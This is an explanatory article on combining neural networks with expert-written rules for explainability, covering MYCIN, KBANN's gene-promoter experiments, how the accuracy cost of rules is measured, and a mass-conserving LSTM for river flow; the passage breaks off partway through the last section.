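# Combining neural networks with expert rules to make decisions explainable, and what the rules cost in performance

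## What it means to combine a neural network with expert rules, and how the cost is measured

A hybrid model is a computer system that uses both a trained neural network and rules written by human experts to produce its output. The rules may be conservation laws from physics, diagnostic criteria from medicine or definitions in formal logic. Engineers build such systems largely because people can read rules but not networks, and in many settings someone is entitled to an explanation of a decision. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) notes that United States banking law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing a loan, whether or not an algorithm was involved. Adding rules also changes how well a system performs, for better or worse. The value of a hybrid model therefore depends on how the rules are combined with the network,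 whether the resulting explanation accurately describes the computation, and how performance changes.

### Expert systems and neural networks

An expert system is a program that draws conclusions by applying if-then rules written by specialists. The best-known example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to help physicians diagnose infections and choose antibiotics. MYCIN had a list of 120 organisms and gathered evidence about them by backward chaining, which means it started with a goal, such as identifying an organism, and looked for rules whose conclusions were relevant to that goal. It then tried to establish each condition of those rules by applying other rules or asking the physician. Few medical rules hold without exception, so most of MYCIN's rules had a certainty factor, a number indicating how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion.

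Because the program worked through explicit rules, it could also display them, using two commands described in *Asking 'Why' in AI* (Preece, 2018). After a conclusion, a physician could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it, with their certainty factors. When the program asked a question, the physician could type WHY to see the goal and sub-goals it was working on.

Systems of this kind proved brittle and hard to scale in complex, noisy environments, according to *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano of 273 studies that combine symbolic knowledge with deep learning. A rule covers the situations its writer foresaw, and somebody has to write and maintain every one. MYCIN's developers could easily follow a short chain of rules, but Preece notes that the harder faults came from unexpected interactions among many rules, where tracing one chain helped little.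 The developers had planned to test the program on hospital wards but never did, and they retired its infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book on the project. The obstacle was the difficulty of bringing such a program into clinical practice, even though studies had rated MYCIN's decision-making as excellent.

A neural network learns from examples. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to the next layer, which does the same. During training, an algorithm gradually changes the weights so that the outputs move closer to the right answers for a set of examples. Nobody has to write down what a tumour looks like or how a sentence works, and on images, sound and text this approach has given far better results than hand-written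 rules. But the trained network is a large collection of numbers that doesn't include reasons for its outputs. Preece observes that a trace of rules may or may not help a user, but that the weights of a multi-layer network are unlikely to be informative to anyone.

### Laws, rules of thumb and correlations

The word "rule" covers statements with very different kinds of support. A causal law from science describes how one thing causes another, or what a physical process can and cannot do. An expert's rule of thumb summarizes experience, and the expert may not be able to explain exactly why it works. A correlation is a pattern that a person or an algorithm has found in data.

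MYCIN held all of these in one format. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives examples of a causal association (streptomycin can cause deafness), a heuristic drawn from practice (drugs taken by mouth are less reliable in children than injections), a statistical correlation (outbreaks of meningococcal meningitis go with crowded living conditions), a definition (all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods) and a chance association (at the developers' own institution, *E. coli* had infected proportionally more left-handed than right-handed people). The program performed well without distinguishing among these types, but its developers came to think that keeping them apart would make a knowledge base easier to build, maintain and understand.

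The difference matters to anyone reading an explanation. A conservation law should hold in a new country or decade, a rule of thumb holds where conditions resemble those in which the expert learned it, and a correlation may fail as soon as the population changes. All three can be written as "if A then B", so a decision based on the left-handedness rule would be easy to read but still bad.

### Where the rules enter

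Suppose a hospital wants a network to sort patients into high and low risk from their records, and its physicians insist that a pregnant patient with diabetes count as high-risk, a rule Stan and colleagues use as a toy example of a logical constraint. The engineers could put this rule in at least five places.

Designers can put an expert rule in the network's input. A small program applies the rule before the network runs and adds an entry, "pregnant and diabetic: yes", to the record. Anyone can check that entry when the decision is made, but they can't see how the network uses it, since training may have given the entry a large weight or almost none.

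Engineers can build the rule into the structure of the network. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a method that converts experts' rules into an initial network, trains it on data to refine the rules, and then extracts the revised rules. In the hospital's case, the engineers would create a unit that becomes active only when both conditions hold and connect it to the high-risk output. If they freeze the connection and make it strong enough to outweigh all other evidence, the rule stays readable and becomes a hard constraint, a rule built into the model's structure so that no output can break it. If they let training alter the connection, the unit's meaning may change, and someone will have to inspect the trained weights to find out whether it has. Concept bottleneck models are also readable because of their structure, which requires them to predict named properties such as "bone spur present"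 before they decide.

A third place to put a rule is the training objective. Training normally minimises L, the error on the examples. Engineers can have it minimise L + λR instead, where R measures how far the outputs break the rule and λ sets how much that counts. If the network gives a pregnant diabetic patient a 0.7 probability of high risk and the rule requires 1, the shortfall is 0.3, and with λ at 2 the penalty adds 0.6 to the total. Training will then raise the probability, unless the examples favour a lower one, in which case it settles on a compromise. A rule added this way is called a soft constraint, because the trained model can still break it. A larger λ makes the model follow the rule more closely, but Stan and colleagues warn that it can lower accuracy if the rule is incomplete or wrong.

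After training, the penalty no longer applies and only the network's weights remain. The hospital can test whether each patient's output complies with the rule, which is useful, but compliance does not explain the decision, because the hospital cannot show that the network used the rule to reach it.

Engineers can also place a rule-based module after the network. The network turns raw input, such as a scanned letter from a family doctor, into symbols such as "pregnant" and "diabetic", and a separate program applies the rule to them. This final step produces the answer and can be fully inspected, but how the network arrived at the symbols cannot. Worse, training can lead to a reasoning shortcut, in which the network attaches the wrong meanings to the symbols but the rules still give correct answers. A rule-based search can also control the process and use a network for suggestions, as programs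 that play board games have long done. The search leaves a readable record, but there is no such record of how the network produced its suggestions.

Last, the rule can act as a filter on outputs. If the network outputs "low risk" for a patient who is pregnant and diabetic, the filter changes the answer to "high risk". This is again a hard constraint, provided the patient's record is correct. When the filter changes an answer, the rule completely explains the outcome. For every other patient, it shows only that the network's answer was permitted. Beaudouin and colleagues mention a stricter variant, proposed for air combat, in which engineers embed a dictionary of all the actions the system may take and train the system to select among them. An investigator could then always find the selected action in the dictionary, but not the reason it was selected over the others.

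### Faithful explanation

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the output. A plausible explanation of a diagnosis may have nothing to do with how the system reached it, and physicians reading the explanation could not tell.

Many popular methods explain a network after the fact. LIME, one of the earliest, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the network's response to each, and fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum of a few features, to those responses to serve as the explanation. Beaudouin and colleagues call this an educated guess that is not guaranteed to match the network's internal workings, since the method has no access to them and usually handles a simplified version of the input. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) adds that two such methods, or one method with two settings, can produce different explanations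 of the same prediction. The same doubt applies to rules extracted from a finished network, as in 79 of the 273 studies reviewed by Stan and colleagues, because these rules approximate the network's behaviour and play no part in its decisions.

Rules that take part in the computation are more likely to explain it faithfully, but they explain only the part they carry out. Even MYCIN, which had no neural network, was not fully transparent. Its HOW and WHY traces covered the rule base, but ordinary program code drew up the lists of recommended drugs. Preece points out that this code was opaque to users and played no part in the explanations. The unexplained share is usually larger in a hybrid model, where it may include the whole path from an image to the first symbol.

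An explanation can also be faithful without being satisfying. One of MYCIN's rules removed the antibiotic tetracycline from consideration for young children because it discolours developing teeth, but the rule mentions neither teeth nor discolouration. A trace that displays the rule describes the computation accurately but leaves out what a parent would want to know. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, wrote an essay that year asking why such a simple rule was so difficult to understand, as Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, he argues that rules in such a system play different roles and rest on different kinds of justification, and that much of this background lies outside the rules. The MYCIN group ran into this problem when they tried to teach medical students from the rule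 base, because their tutoring program could not justify the rules it taught.

Size also matters, because a person can follow any decision tree given enough time, but can't follow one with thousands of branches while a patient waits.

### Capability cost and fair comparison

The capability cost of a set of rules is the performance lost by adding them. Researchers measure it by comparing the hybrid model with an unconstrained network, which is a neural network trained on the same data without the expert rules. If the unconstrained network classifies 90% of test cases correctly and the hybrid model 88%, the capability cost is two percentage points. If the hybrid model reaches 91%, the rules have improved performance and the cost is minus one point.

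Subtracting the score of the system with rules from the score of the unconstrained network shows how much performance the rules lose only if the comparison is fair, which is hard to arrange. Both systems must have the same training data. This condition fails more often than one might expect, because rules tend to come with extra information. For example, a model that must predict named medical findings needs training examples labelled with those findings, and the unconstrained network may never have seen the labels. Both systems also need comparable tuning, since every network has settings that its builders choose by trial, such as its size and the speed of training. If a team spends months tuning its own design and an afternoon tuning the rival, the difference in scores will reflect the difference in effort. Finally, both systems must be tested on the same cases, none of them used in training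 or tuning. Even a fair comparison can mislead if the test set is small, since one percentage point of accuracy on 400 cases is four cases.

Wang and Lin offer a clear example of how to display the cost, although their system differs from a hybrid model as defined above. An algorithm finds their rules in data, without an expert, and in most of their tests the opaque model is a large collection of decision trees rather than a neural network. The system first checks each case against a short list of positive rules and answers yes if any of them applies. If none does, it checks a list of negative rules and answers no if any of those applies. Cases that match neither list go to the opaque model.

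Wang and Lin define transparency as the share of cases that the rules decide. An opaque model alone has transparency 0, and a stand-alone interpretable model has transparency 1. They vary the weight given to transparency in training to produce a series of systems between these two, and plot each system's accuracy against its transparency. The resulting curve, which they call an efficient frontier, shows how much accuracy a user gives up to get readable reasons for a larger share of cases.

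They split each of four datasets into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and tuned the opaque and interpretable baselines by cross-validation, which means training repeatedly on part of the training data and checking on the rest. On census records, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, accuracy stayed almost flat as transparency rose to about 50%. One combined system used two rules, which decided 71.6% of cases, and reached 85.0% accuracy, against 85.6% for the opaque model alone. On a survey about young people's exposure to violence, two rules decided 80% of cases at 90.6% accuracy, against 90.4% for the opaque model. On the other two datasets, about coupon offers and police stops, accuracy fell steadily as transparency rose.

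For the cases that the rules decide, the explanation is guaranteed to be faithful because the rule itself makes the decision. But the rule may only describe a correlation. One of the census rules predicts low income for anyone aged 41 or under who has no capital gains, works fewer than 40 hours a week and is not married to a civilian spouse. This explains why the person was predicted to have a low income, but not why their income would be low. The 28.4% of people whose cases the rules don't decide get no explanation. Wang and Lin drew the curve from test results, so anyone who uses it to pick the most attractive point needs fresh cases to measure how good that choice was.

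Lost accuracy is only one cost of making decisions explainable. Beaudouin and colleagues list seven kinds of cost that explanation can bring, including designing the explanations, storing decision logs and exposing trade secrets. Lost accuracy can still matter most. Beaudouin and colleagues cite estimates that criminal transfers make up 1–2% of world economic output and that the authorities seize less than 1% of them, so a slightly less accurate detector might let through a great deal of money.

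### Why a rule can lower or raise performance

A rule narrows the range of functions a model can represent. If the true relationship lies outside that range, the model has an error that no amount of data will remove, called approximation error. But a narrower range also leaves less to learn from the data, which reduces estimation error, the error that comes from having a limited number of noisy examples. The rule helps if it reduces estimation error by more than it increases approximation error.

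Suppose, for example, that the true relationship is y = x + 0.5x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each measurement of y carries random noise with a variance of 0.1. An expert who believes that y is proportional to x supplies the rule y = ax, which leaves only a to be found. The best value of a is the average of x·y divided by the average of x², which is (1/3 + 1/8) ÷ (1/3) = 1.375. Even with that value, the average squared gap between the line and the true curve is the average of (0.5x² − 0.375x)², or 0.05 − 0.09375 + 0.046875 = 0.003125. More data cannot reduce this error as long as the rule is kept.

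In addition to its permanent error, the rule has estimation error. For models fitted by least squares, this is roughly the noise variance times the number of fitted parameters, divided by the number of examples n. With a noise variance of 0.1 and one parameter, the rule's estimation error is 0.1/n. A rival model with ten parameters that can represent the true curve exactly has no permanent error, but its estimation error is 10 × 0.1/n, or 1/n.

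| Number of examples | Error with the rule (0.003125 + 0.1/n) | Error of the ten-parameter model (1/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.004125 | 0.010000 |
| 288 | 0.003472 | 0.003472 |
| 1,000 | 0.003225 | 0.001000 |

With 100 examples, the wrong rule gives less than half the error of the correct but flexible model. The two errors are equal at 288 examples, and with 1,000 the rule's error is more than three times as large. The rule stays useful for longer when the data are noisier, and doubling the noise variance moves the point where the errors are equal to 576 examples.

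If the expert had supplied the correct rule, y = x + bx², and left the model to estimate only b, the error would have been 0.1/n, a tenth of the flexible model's at every sample size. A correct rule keeps helping as data accumulate, though by smaller and smaller amounts. A wrong rule may do no harm while data are scarce. Because the effect of a rule depends on the sample size, a study that measures the performance loss at only one size doesn't show how large it would be at others.

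The calculations do not apply exactly to real neural networks, but the two opposing effects are still present. Modern networks often predict well even with more parameters than training examples, partly because the training procedure favours some solutions over others, so counting weights cannot locate the crossing point. Soft constraints add an intermediate option, since a penalty pulls the model towards the rule but strong evidence can outweigh it.

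### The dispute over a general trade-off

Many people in the field have assumed that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The best-known illustration of this belief is a chart from the Explainable AI programme that DARPA, the research agency of the United States Department of Defense, launched in 2016. The chart compares machine-learning methods by performance and explainability, with deep learning high on performance and low on explainability, and decision trees the reverse. The programme aimed to move methods towards having both. The chart shows what people expected and is not based on measurements.

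Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputed the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that complex and simple methods often perform similarly on well-prepared structured data, meaning tables whose columns already stand for something, such as age or number of previous arrests. She also argued that being able to read a model helps analysts notice mistakes and improve it. On this view, the trade-off is a myth, or at least not a general law. Beaudouin and colleagues take a position in between, attributing the trade-off largely to the designers of most algorithms, who considered only accuracy.

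The baseline results in Wang and Lin allow a modest check of Rudin's argument, as all four of their datasets are structured. They trained three opaque models and six interpretable ones on each. The best opaque model was more accurate than the best interpretable one by 1.2 points on the census data and 2.3 points on the police stops. On the survey of young people, an interpretable model that computes a weighted sum of features came out half a point ahead. But it used 303 features, too many for anyone to take in, and half a point is only four people in a test set of about 800. These three results fit Rudin's argument fairly well, but the results on the coupon data do not. There the best opaque model reached 77.4% and the best interpretable one 67.8%, a gap of almost ten points. With roughly 400 test cases, some of that gap may be luck, though hardly all of it. Rudin could reply that better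 preparation of the data might have closed the gap, which is possible, but the experiment cannot settle this.

The comparisons above are between fully interpretable models and fully opaque ones. A network with a few expert rules added is a different case, and it often works on images or text, where Rudin's argument about structured data does not directly apply. Stan and colleagues reviewed work on such networks published between January 2017 and June 2025. They report that imposing logical, physical or similar constraints during training can enforce the properties users expect, with only small differences in accuracy from unconstrained baselines. Models with built-in reasoning steps often match the baselines on synthetic or compositional test problems, but some still score a few points lower on real-world data.

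That summary is the reviewers' overall reading of the literature, not a pooled estimate. They found that studies varied widely in how they evaluated their methods. Researchers who publish a new method also usually choose and tune the baseline themselves, which tends to make the method look better. We therefore can't assume that another system will also lose "a few points"; its performance loss has to be measured on its own task.

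## Biologists' rules written into a network that recognises gene promoters

A promoter is a short stretch of DNA just before the start of a gene, where a protein called RNA polymerase binds to begin reading the gene. Laboratory experiments can detect promoters, but the Human Genome Project was going to produce sequences faster than laboratories could study them. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, used promoter recognition to test KBANN, a hybrid model that turns experts' rules into a neural network and then trains the network on examples. They also trained unconstrained networks on the same sequences, so their results directly measure how the rules affected performance.

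### The biologists' rules

DNA can be written as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, one for each type of nucleotide. Every example in the promoter data is a string of 57 letters, 50 before the point where the cell would start reading the gene and 7 after it. There are 106 examples, 53 of them promoters.

M. Noordewier, a DNA expert, drew up 14 rules from the biological literature. Under the top rule, a sequence is a promoter if it has both "contact" and "conformation". Contact means the polymerase can touch the DNA in two places, about 35 and 10 letters before the gene, which biologists call the minus-35 and minus-10 regions. Conformation means the DNA has a shape that aligns those two places. The rules include four alternative letter patterns for each region and four for conformation. For example, one of the minus-10 patterns is TATAAT starting exactly 14 letters before the gene.

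These rules are useless as an expert system. None of the 53 promoters satisfies them, so they classify every sequence as a non-promoter and are right half the time. Real promoters resemble the patterns without matching them letter for letter, but the rules join their conditions with a strict "and", so a sequence that narrowly misses even one condition is rejected.

### Translating a rule into a unit

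KBANN creates a unit for each conclusion in the rules. The unit outputs 1/(1 + e^−(s − θ)), where s is the sum of its weighted inputs and θ is a threshold. This output is close to 1 when s is well above θ and close to 0 when s is well below it. A condition that must be true gets a weight of 4, and a condition that must be false gets −4. The threshold θ is 4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of conditions that must be true.

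For the rule "A if B and C and not D", the weights are therefore 4, 4 and −4, and the threshold is 4 × 1.5 = 6. If B and C are true and D is false, the sum is 8, which is 2 above the threshold, and the output is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. If B is true but C and D are false, the sum is 4 and the output is about 0.12. The output is also about 0.12 if all three are true, because D's weight cancels one of the others.

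When several rules lead to the same conclusion, each rule gets its own unit, and another unit with a threshold of 2 becomes active if any of them is active. Without the separate units, letters from two different patterns could together trigger the conclusion even though neither pattern was present.

A rule that requires six letters to match becomes a unit with six weights of 4 and a threshold of 22. The unit outputs 0.88 when all six letters match and 0.12 when only five do. If training lowers the threshold to 18, five matching letters are enough to produce 0.88, so the rule changes from "all six letters" to "any five of the six".

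KBANN then adds inputs and links that the experts may have left out. It creates input units for letters that the rules don't mention, connects all units in neighbouring layers with links of zero weight, and adds a tiny random number to every weight. At this point the network still gives the same answers as the rules, but training can strengthen the new links if they are useful.

### What training changes

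KBANN trains the network by backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting the weights. With the usual error measure, the squared difference between output and target, the correction to an output a whose target is d is proportional to (d − a) × a × (1 − a). If the network gives a real promoter an output of 0.01, the correction is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. A network built from these rules starts out confidently rejecting every promoter, so with this measure it would learn very slowly from promoters, the examples most important for correcting it.

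Towell and Shavlik used a different measure, cross-entropy, which makes the correction proportional to d − a alone, so the same mistake produces a correction about a hundred times as large. They found that this shortened training and improved accuracy on new sequences.

The biologists' rules determine only the network's starting point. Training is free to overwrite them, so they are neither a hard constraint nor a soft one. Towell and Shavlik describe an optional penalty that grows as the weights move away from their starting values, which would have kept the network closer to the rules, but they did not use it in these experiments.

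### Accuracy with few and many examples

With only 106 sequences, Towell and Shavlik trained on 105, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until every sequence had been tested. To reduce the influence of chance, they repeated the whole procedure with eleven orderings of the data and ten sets of starting weights, which meant training 11,660 networks for each design. For each ordering, they averaged the outputs of the ten networks, and they counted a sequence as an error only if the result was wrong in most orderings.

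KBANN made fewer errors than all six methods that learned from examples alone, and the differences were statistically significant. The six included an unconstrained network with 23 hidden units, a decision-tree program and a nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new sequence the label of the most similar known one. One of these comparisons is open to question, because the developers of a method called PEBLS had reported only four errors on the promoter data, which Towell and Shavlik could not reproduce with their own version of it. KBANN also did better than two techniques that biologists had proposed.

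A second experiment varied the number of training sequences and held out 26 for testing. On the smallest training sets, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the unconstrained network's. With 80 training sequences, the difference was about four points, or roughly one of the 26 test sequences. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the unconstrained network needed more than 50. The biologists' rules therefore improved accuracy at every training-set size, as one would expect when rules reduce what a network must learn from scarce data.

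The results were different on a larger problem, recognising splice junctions, where a cell cuts out unneeded genetic material on the way to making a protein. The network had to tell two types of junction from each other and from sequences with neither. Towell and Shavlik had 3,190 examples and 23 rules, which classify 61% of the examples correctly without any training. KBANN again led by about 20 points on small training sets, but it was two points behind the unconstrained network after training on the largest set, of about 2,400 examples.

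Towell and Shavlik offer two explanations. The splice-junction rules contain few intermediate conclusions, so they give the network little useful structure. The rules may also keep the network near the solution they describe, which matters more once there is enough data to find a better one. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, though the reversal with more data fits the second. On this task, the same rules either improved performance substantially or reduced it slightly, depending on how many examples were available.

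### Reading the trained network

Before training, anyone can read the rules back from the weights, which are all 4, −4 or close to 0. After training, the weights on the promoter network's roughly 3,000 links have many different values, and some of the added links have grown stronger. The unit for the minus-10 region may now respond to letters elsewhere in the sequence. Training doesn't prevent this because it measures only the final answer.

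Towell and Shavlik's method in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* assumes that training does not much change what each unit stands for, so that the biologists' labels still apply, and that each unit is nearly always fully on or fully off. They report that the trained networks they examined met both conditions, though they give no measure of how closely. If they are right, the minus-10 unit still detects a minus-10 region, but training has made its exact definition hard to read.

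Searching for every combination of inputs that would switch a unit on can recover the definition, but it produces far too many combinations, and the resulting rules are repetitive. Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of these rules amounted to "at least M of these N conditions are true", and designed a method to find rules of that form directly.

In one example, a unit has a threshold of 10.9 and seven inputs. Inputs A, C and F have weights near 6, and the other four have weights near 1. The method groups similar weights and replaces each with its group's average, here 6.1 and 1.1. It then removes any group that can't affect the outcome. Here it removes the four weak inputs, because one strong input and all four weak ones add up to only 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two strong inputs alone add up to 12.2. Finally, the method retrains the thresholds with the weights fixed and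 writes the unit as a rule: "at least two of A, C and F".

For the promoter network, this produced nine rules in place of 3,000 links. Some are easy to compare with the biologists' rules. For example, one of the original minus-10 patterns allowed any letter at position −11, and a very similar extracted rule requires A or T there. Four of the nine are harder to follow because they are still weighted sums compared with a threshold, and Towell and Shavlik themselves call the set "somewhat murky". The set contains no conformation rules because the network no longer used them after training.

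The extracted rules were at least as accurate as the network on sequences held out from training, though the difference was not statistically significant. The rules had been significantly more accurate in earlier tests, but that advantage disappeared when Towell and Shavlik changed the training to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples. They suggest that extraction also removes some of those details.

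The nine rules only approximate the network, because they may disagree with it on some sequences even though they are equally accurate. That accuracy means a laboratory could use the rules instead of the network to make decisions, and the rules would then explain those decisions faithfully.

### Whether the network was needed

If counting matched letters is enough, a simpler program might do as well as KBANN. Donoho and Rendell, in *Rerepresenting and Restructuring Domain Theories*, argue that KBANN's strength may come from allowing partial matches, and that a neural network is only one way to do this. Their program scores how nearly a sequence satisfies each rule. A condition scores 1 if it holds and −1 if it doesn't. An "and" takes the average of its conditions' scores, and an "or" takes the maximum. A sequence that matches four letters of a five-letter pattern scores (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The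 program passes these scores to a standard decision-tree method, whose output people can read.

Averaged over 50 random splits of the 106 sequences, this program was more accurate than KBANN on all but the smallest training sets. Donoho and Rendell took the KBANN results from the earlier paper, which used different splits, so small differences mean little. On splice junctions their program was slightly less accurate than KBANN. When they tested each group of promoter rules separately, the minus-35 and minus-10 rules each improved accuracy significantly, but the conformation rules did not. This agrees with what the extraction method found in the trained network.

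### Adding rules that the experts left out

Training can weaken or adjust KBANN's rules, but it can't add a new one, because the number of units stays fixed. Opitz and Shavlik demonstrate this in *Connectionist Theory Refinement* with a small artificial problem. They gave KBANN two rules for an intermediate conclusion, but the correct answers depended on three. Even after training on every possible example, the network had not fully learned the task. A user can add spare units before training, but must guess how many are needed and where to put them.

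To find where to add units, their program TopGen trains the KBANN network and counts how often each unit seems to cause an error by being off when it should be on, or on when it should be off. If a unit is off too often, TopGen adds a new unit that works like an alternative rule, and if it is on too often, the new unit works like an extra condition. TopGen then trains the enlarged networks and continues from the best one. It stopped improving after 10 to 30 networks because it only added to the original design.

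REGENT, the successor to TopGen, uses a genetic algorithm to search more widely. It begins with 20 variations of the KBANN network and creates new ones by combining parts of two networks or by adding units as TopGen does. When it combines networks, it tends to keep strongly linked units together so that whole rules stay intact. One run covered 500 networks and took about four days of computing time. On a later promoter collection with 936 sequences and 31 rules, REGENT's error rate was 4.2%, a third lower than KBANN's.

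Opitz and Shavlik also ran the search from random networks, without the biologists' rules. The error rate rose from 4.2% to 5.1% on promoters and from 4.1% to 6.3% on splice junctions, and both differences were statistically significant. This comparison is an unusually fair measure of what the rules contribute, because both versions had the same data and the same amount of searching.

The search made the networks harder to read. The promoter networks averaged 31 hidden units in KBANN and 75 in REGENT, and Opitz and Shavlik found that large parts of the networks were unused or duplicated other parts. The added units also have no biological label, so a reader has to work out what each one detects.

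It is less clear how much KBANN itself gains on the 936 sequences. Opitz and Shavlik report that it did much better than the best of their unconstrained networks. But *Empirical learning aided by weak domain knowledge* (Al Iqbal, 2010) gives accuracies of 93.70% for KBANN and 93.45% for an unconstrained network on a collection of the same size from the same archive, a difference of about two sequences. The two sources seem to disagree about the unconstrained network, because REGENT's results imply an accuracy of about 93.7% for KBANN, which matches Al Iqbal's figure. Opitz and Shavlik's unconstrained network may not have been fully trained, since they used 20 passes through the data and Al Iqbal used 100.

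Al Iqbal's own method used the biologists' rules only to rank the positions in the sequence by importance, and reached 94.97%. The rules may therefore help partly by directing the network to the important positions. Towell and Shavlik had concluded from their tests that KBANN benefited both from this guidance and from the intermediate conclusions in the rules.

### Injecting wrong rules

Towell and Shavlik reported that KBANN could still benefit from rules containing many errors. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) tested correct and wrong rules on the splice-junction data and on the census income-prediction task that Wang and Lin used. They injected the rules into a three-layer network with a software tool and trained it on either 70% or 30% of the data.

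| Rules injected | Share of data used for training | Accuracy on census income | Accuracy on splice junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 85.52% | 94.37% |
| Correct | 70% | 85.85% | 94.65% |
| Wrong | 70% | 84.13% | 92.42% |
| None | 30% | 83.62% | 91.62% |
| Correct | 30% | 85.07% | 93.04% |

Correct rules raised accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points when training data were limited, but by about 0.3 points with more data. On splice junctions, 0.3 points is about three sequences in a test set of 957, and Garouani and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs. Wrong rules lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on the census data and about 2 points on splice junctions. Training did not fully correct the wrong rules, even with 70% of the data.

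The experiments don't test wrong rules with little data to correct them, which is the most worrying combination. Garouani and colleagues also set out to study incomplete rules, but their results cover only correct and wrong ones. Only the splice-junction rules came from experts. A decision-tree program derived the census rules from the training data, so they gave the network correlations it could have learned from that data.

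Writing the rules into the network did not make it readable either. To see which features mattered, Garouani and colleagues had to use SHAP, which estimates after training how much each feature contributes to a prediction.

### Rules extracted without any experts

The experiments with KBANN and injected rules measure the effect of imposing rules on a network. Extraction experiments measure how much accuracy is lost when readable rules replace a trained network. KBANN involves both, since experts write the first set of rules and an algorithm extracts the second. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) covers only extraction, so its results don't show how much performance is lost by imposing expert knowledge.

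NeuroRule first trains an ordinary network on medical records. It then generates a population of rule sets, scores each by how often it agrees with the network, and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. In some runs it also favours rule sets with fewer conditions. Kodavanti and colleagues tested it on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data. They trained on patients whose measurements were in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the range, and tested both on similar patients and on those with more extreme values, which gave nine comparisons for each group of test patients.

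They conclude that their results challenge the supposed trade-off between performance and explainability. Their main evidence is that accuracy often rose when NeuroRule favoured shorter rule sets, which cut the average number of conditions from 39–197 to 1.5–14. But this only compares rule sets with each other. The short rule sets were less accurate than the network in eight of the nine comparisons on similar patients, by an average of 1.7 points over all nine. On patients with extreme values, the short rule sets were more accurate than the network in seven of nine.

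The network may not have been necessary to produce the short rules. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rule sets directly from the patients' recorded diagnoses, and when they favoured brevity there too, these rule sets were about as accurate as NeuroRule's.

The rules' better results on extreme values also weaken the claim that they explain the network. For heart disease, in the test that used the middle 95% for training, the network classified 71.9% of the extreme cases correctly and the longer NeuroRule rules 85.7%, so the two disagreed on at least 13.8% of those patients. A hospital might reasonably prefer to use the rules for such cases, but it could not use them to explain the network's decisions.

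## The law of mass conservation built into a network that predicts river flow

Training could overwrite the biologists' rules in KBANN. Hydrologists have instead tried a constraint that training cannot overwrite, by building the law of mass conservation into the structure of a network that predicts river flow. Under this law, water that falls on a river basin must either leave it or stay in it. In tests on hundreds of American rivers, the constraint has mostly lowered accuracy a little, except where training data were scarce, even though the law itself is not in doubt.

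### Predicting river flow from the weather

A river basin is the land that drains to one point on a river. The task is to predict each day's flow at that point from the weather up to that day. The river studies below all use CAMELS, a public collection of daily weather and measured flow for 671 United States basins with largely natural flow. The models receive each day's precipitation, minimum and maximum temperature, solar radiation and vapour pressure, and many also receive fixed properties of the basin such as soil and vegetation. Hydrologists express both rain and flow as a depth of water over the basin, in millimetres, so the two can be compared directly.

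The traditional tool is a process model, a set of equations by which scientists describe the path of water from rain to river step by step. By the early 2020s, a neural network called the long short-term memory network (LSTM) was predicting flow more accurately. An LSTM works through the weather record one day at a time, usually a year of it for each prediction, and carries forward a memory made up of numbers called cell states. Each day it updates them as follows:

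c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

Here c(t−1) is yesterday's memory and g(t) is new information computed from today's weather. The forget gate f(t) and the input gate i(t) are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory stays and how much of the new information enters. An output gate o(t) sets how much of each cell the network passes on. The network passes on o(t) × tanh(c(t)), and a final layer combines these values into a predicted flow. The network computes all its gates from the day's inputs and its own previous outputs, using trained weights.

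An LSTM suits rivers because the value in a memory cell can grow over the winter and shrink in spring, much as snowpack does. But the cell values have no physical units, and nothing in the equations limits the predicted flow by the amount of rain, so an LSTM can predict more water than fell.

Hydrologists usually score predictions with the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ(predicted − observed)² ÷ Σ(observed − mean observed)²

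An efficiency of 1 is perfect, and an efficiency of 0 is no better than predicting the river's average flow every day. Suppose the observed flows on three days are 2, 4 and 9 mm, with a mean of 5, and a model predicts 3, 4 and 7. The squared errors add up to 1 + 0 + 4 = 5, and the squared differences between the observed flows and their mean add up to 9 + 1 + 16 = 26, so the efficiency is 1 − 5/26, or about 0.81. Squaring gives large errors more weight, and these tend to occur during floods.

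### A network that keeps a water account

Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, redesigned the LSTM so that its memory cells hold water. The mass-conserving LSTM takes a single law from hydrology and learns everything else from data, unlike hybrids that contain a whole process model. Each day it carries out three steps:

m(t) = R(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) × x(t)

h(t) = o(t) × m(t)

c(t) = (1 − o(t)) × m(t)

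First, R(t) moves yesterday's stored water c(t−1) between the stores, and i(t) divides the day's precipitation x(t) among them. Then a fraction o(t) of the water in each store flows out, and the rest stays for the next day.

The network conserves mass because of how it computes these fractions. It scales the entries of i(t) to add up to 1, so all the rain enters the stores. It scales each column of R(t) in the same way, so water leaving one store arrives in another. In the third step, it subtracts the second step's outflow from the stores.

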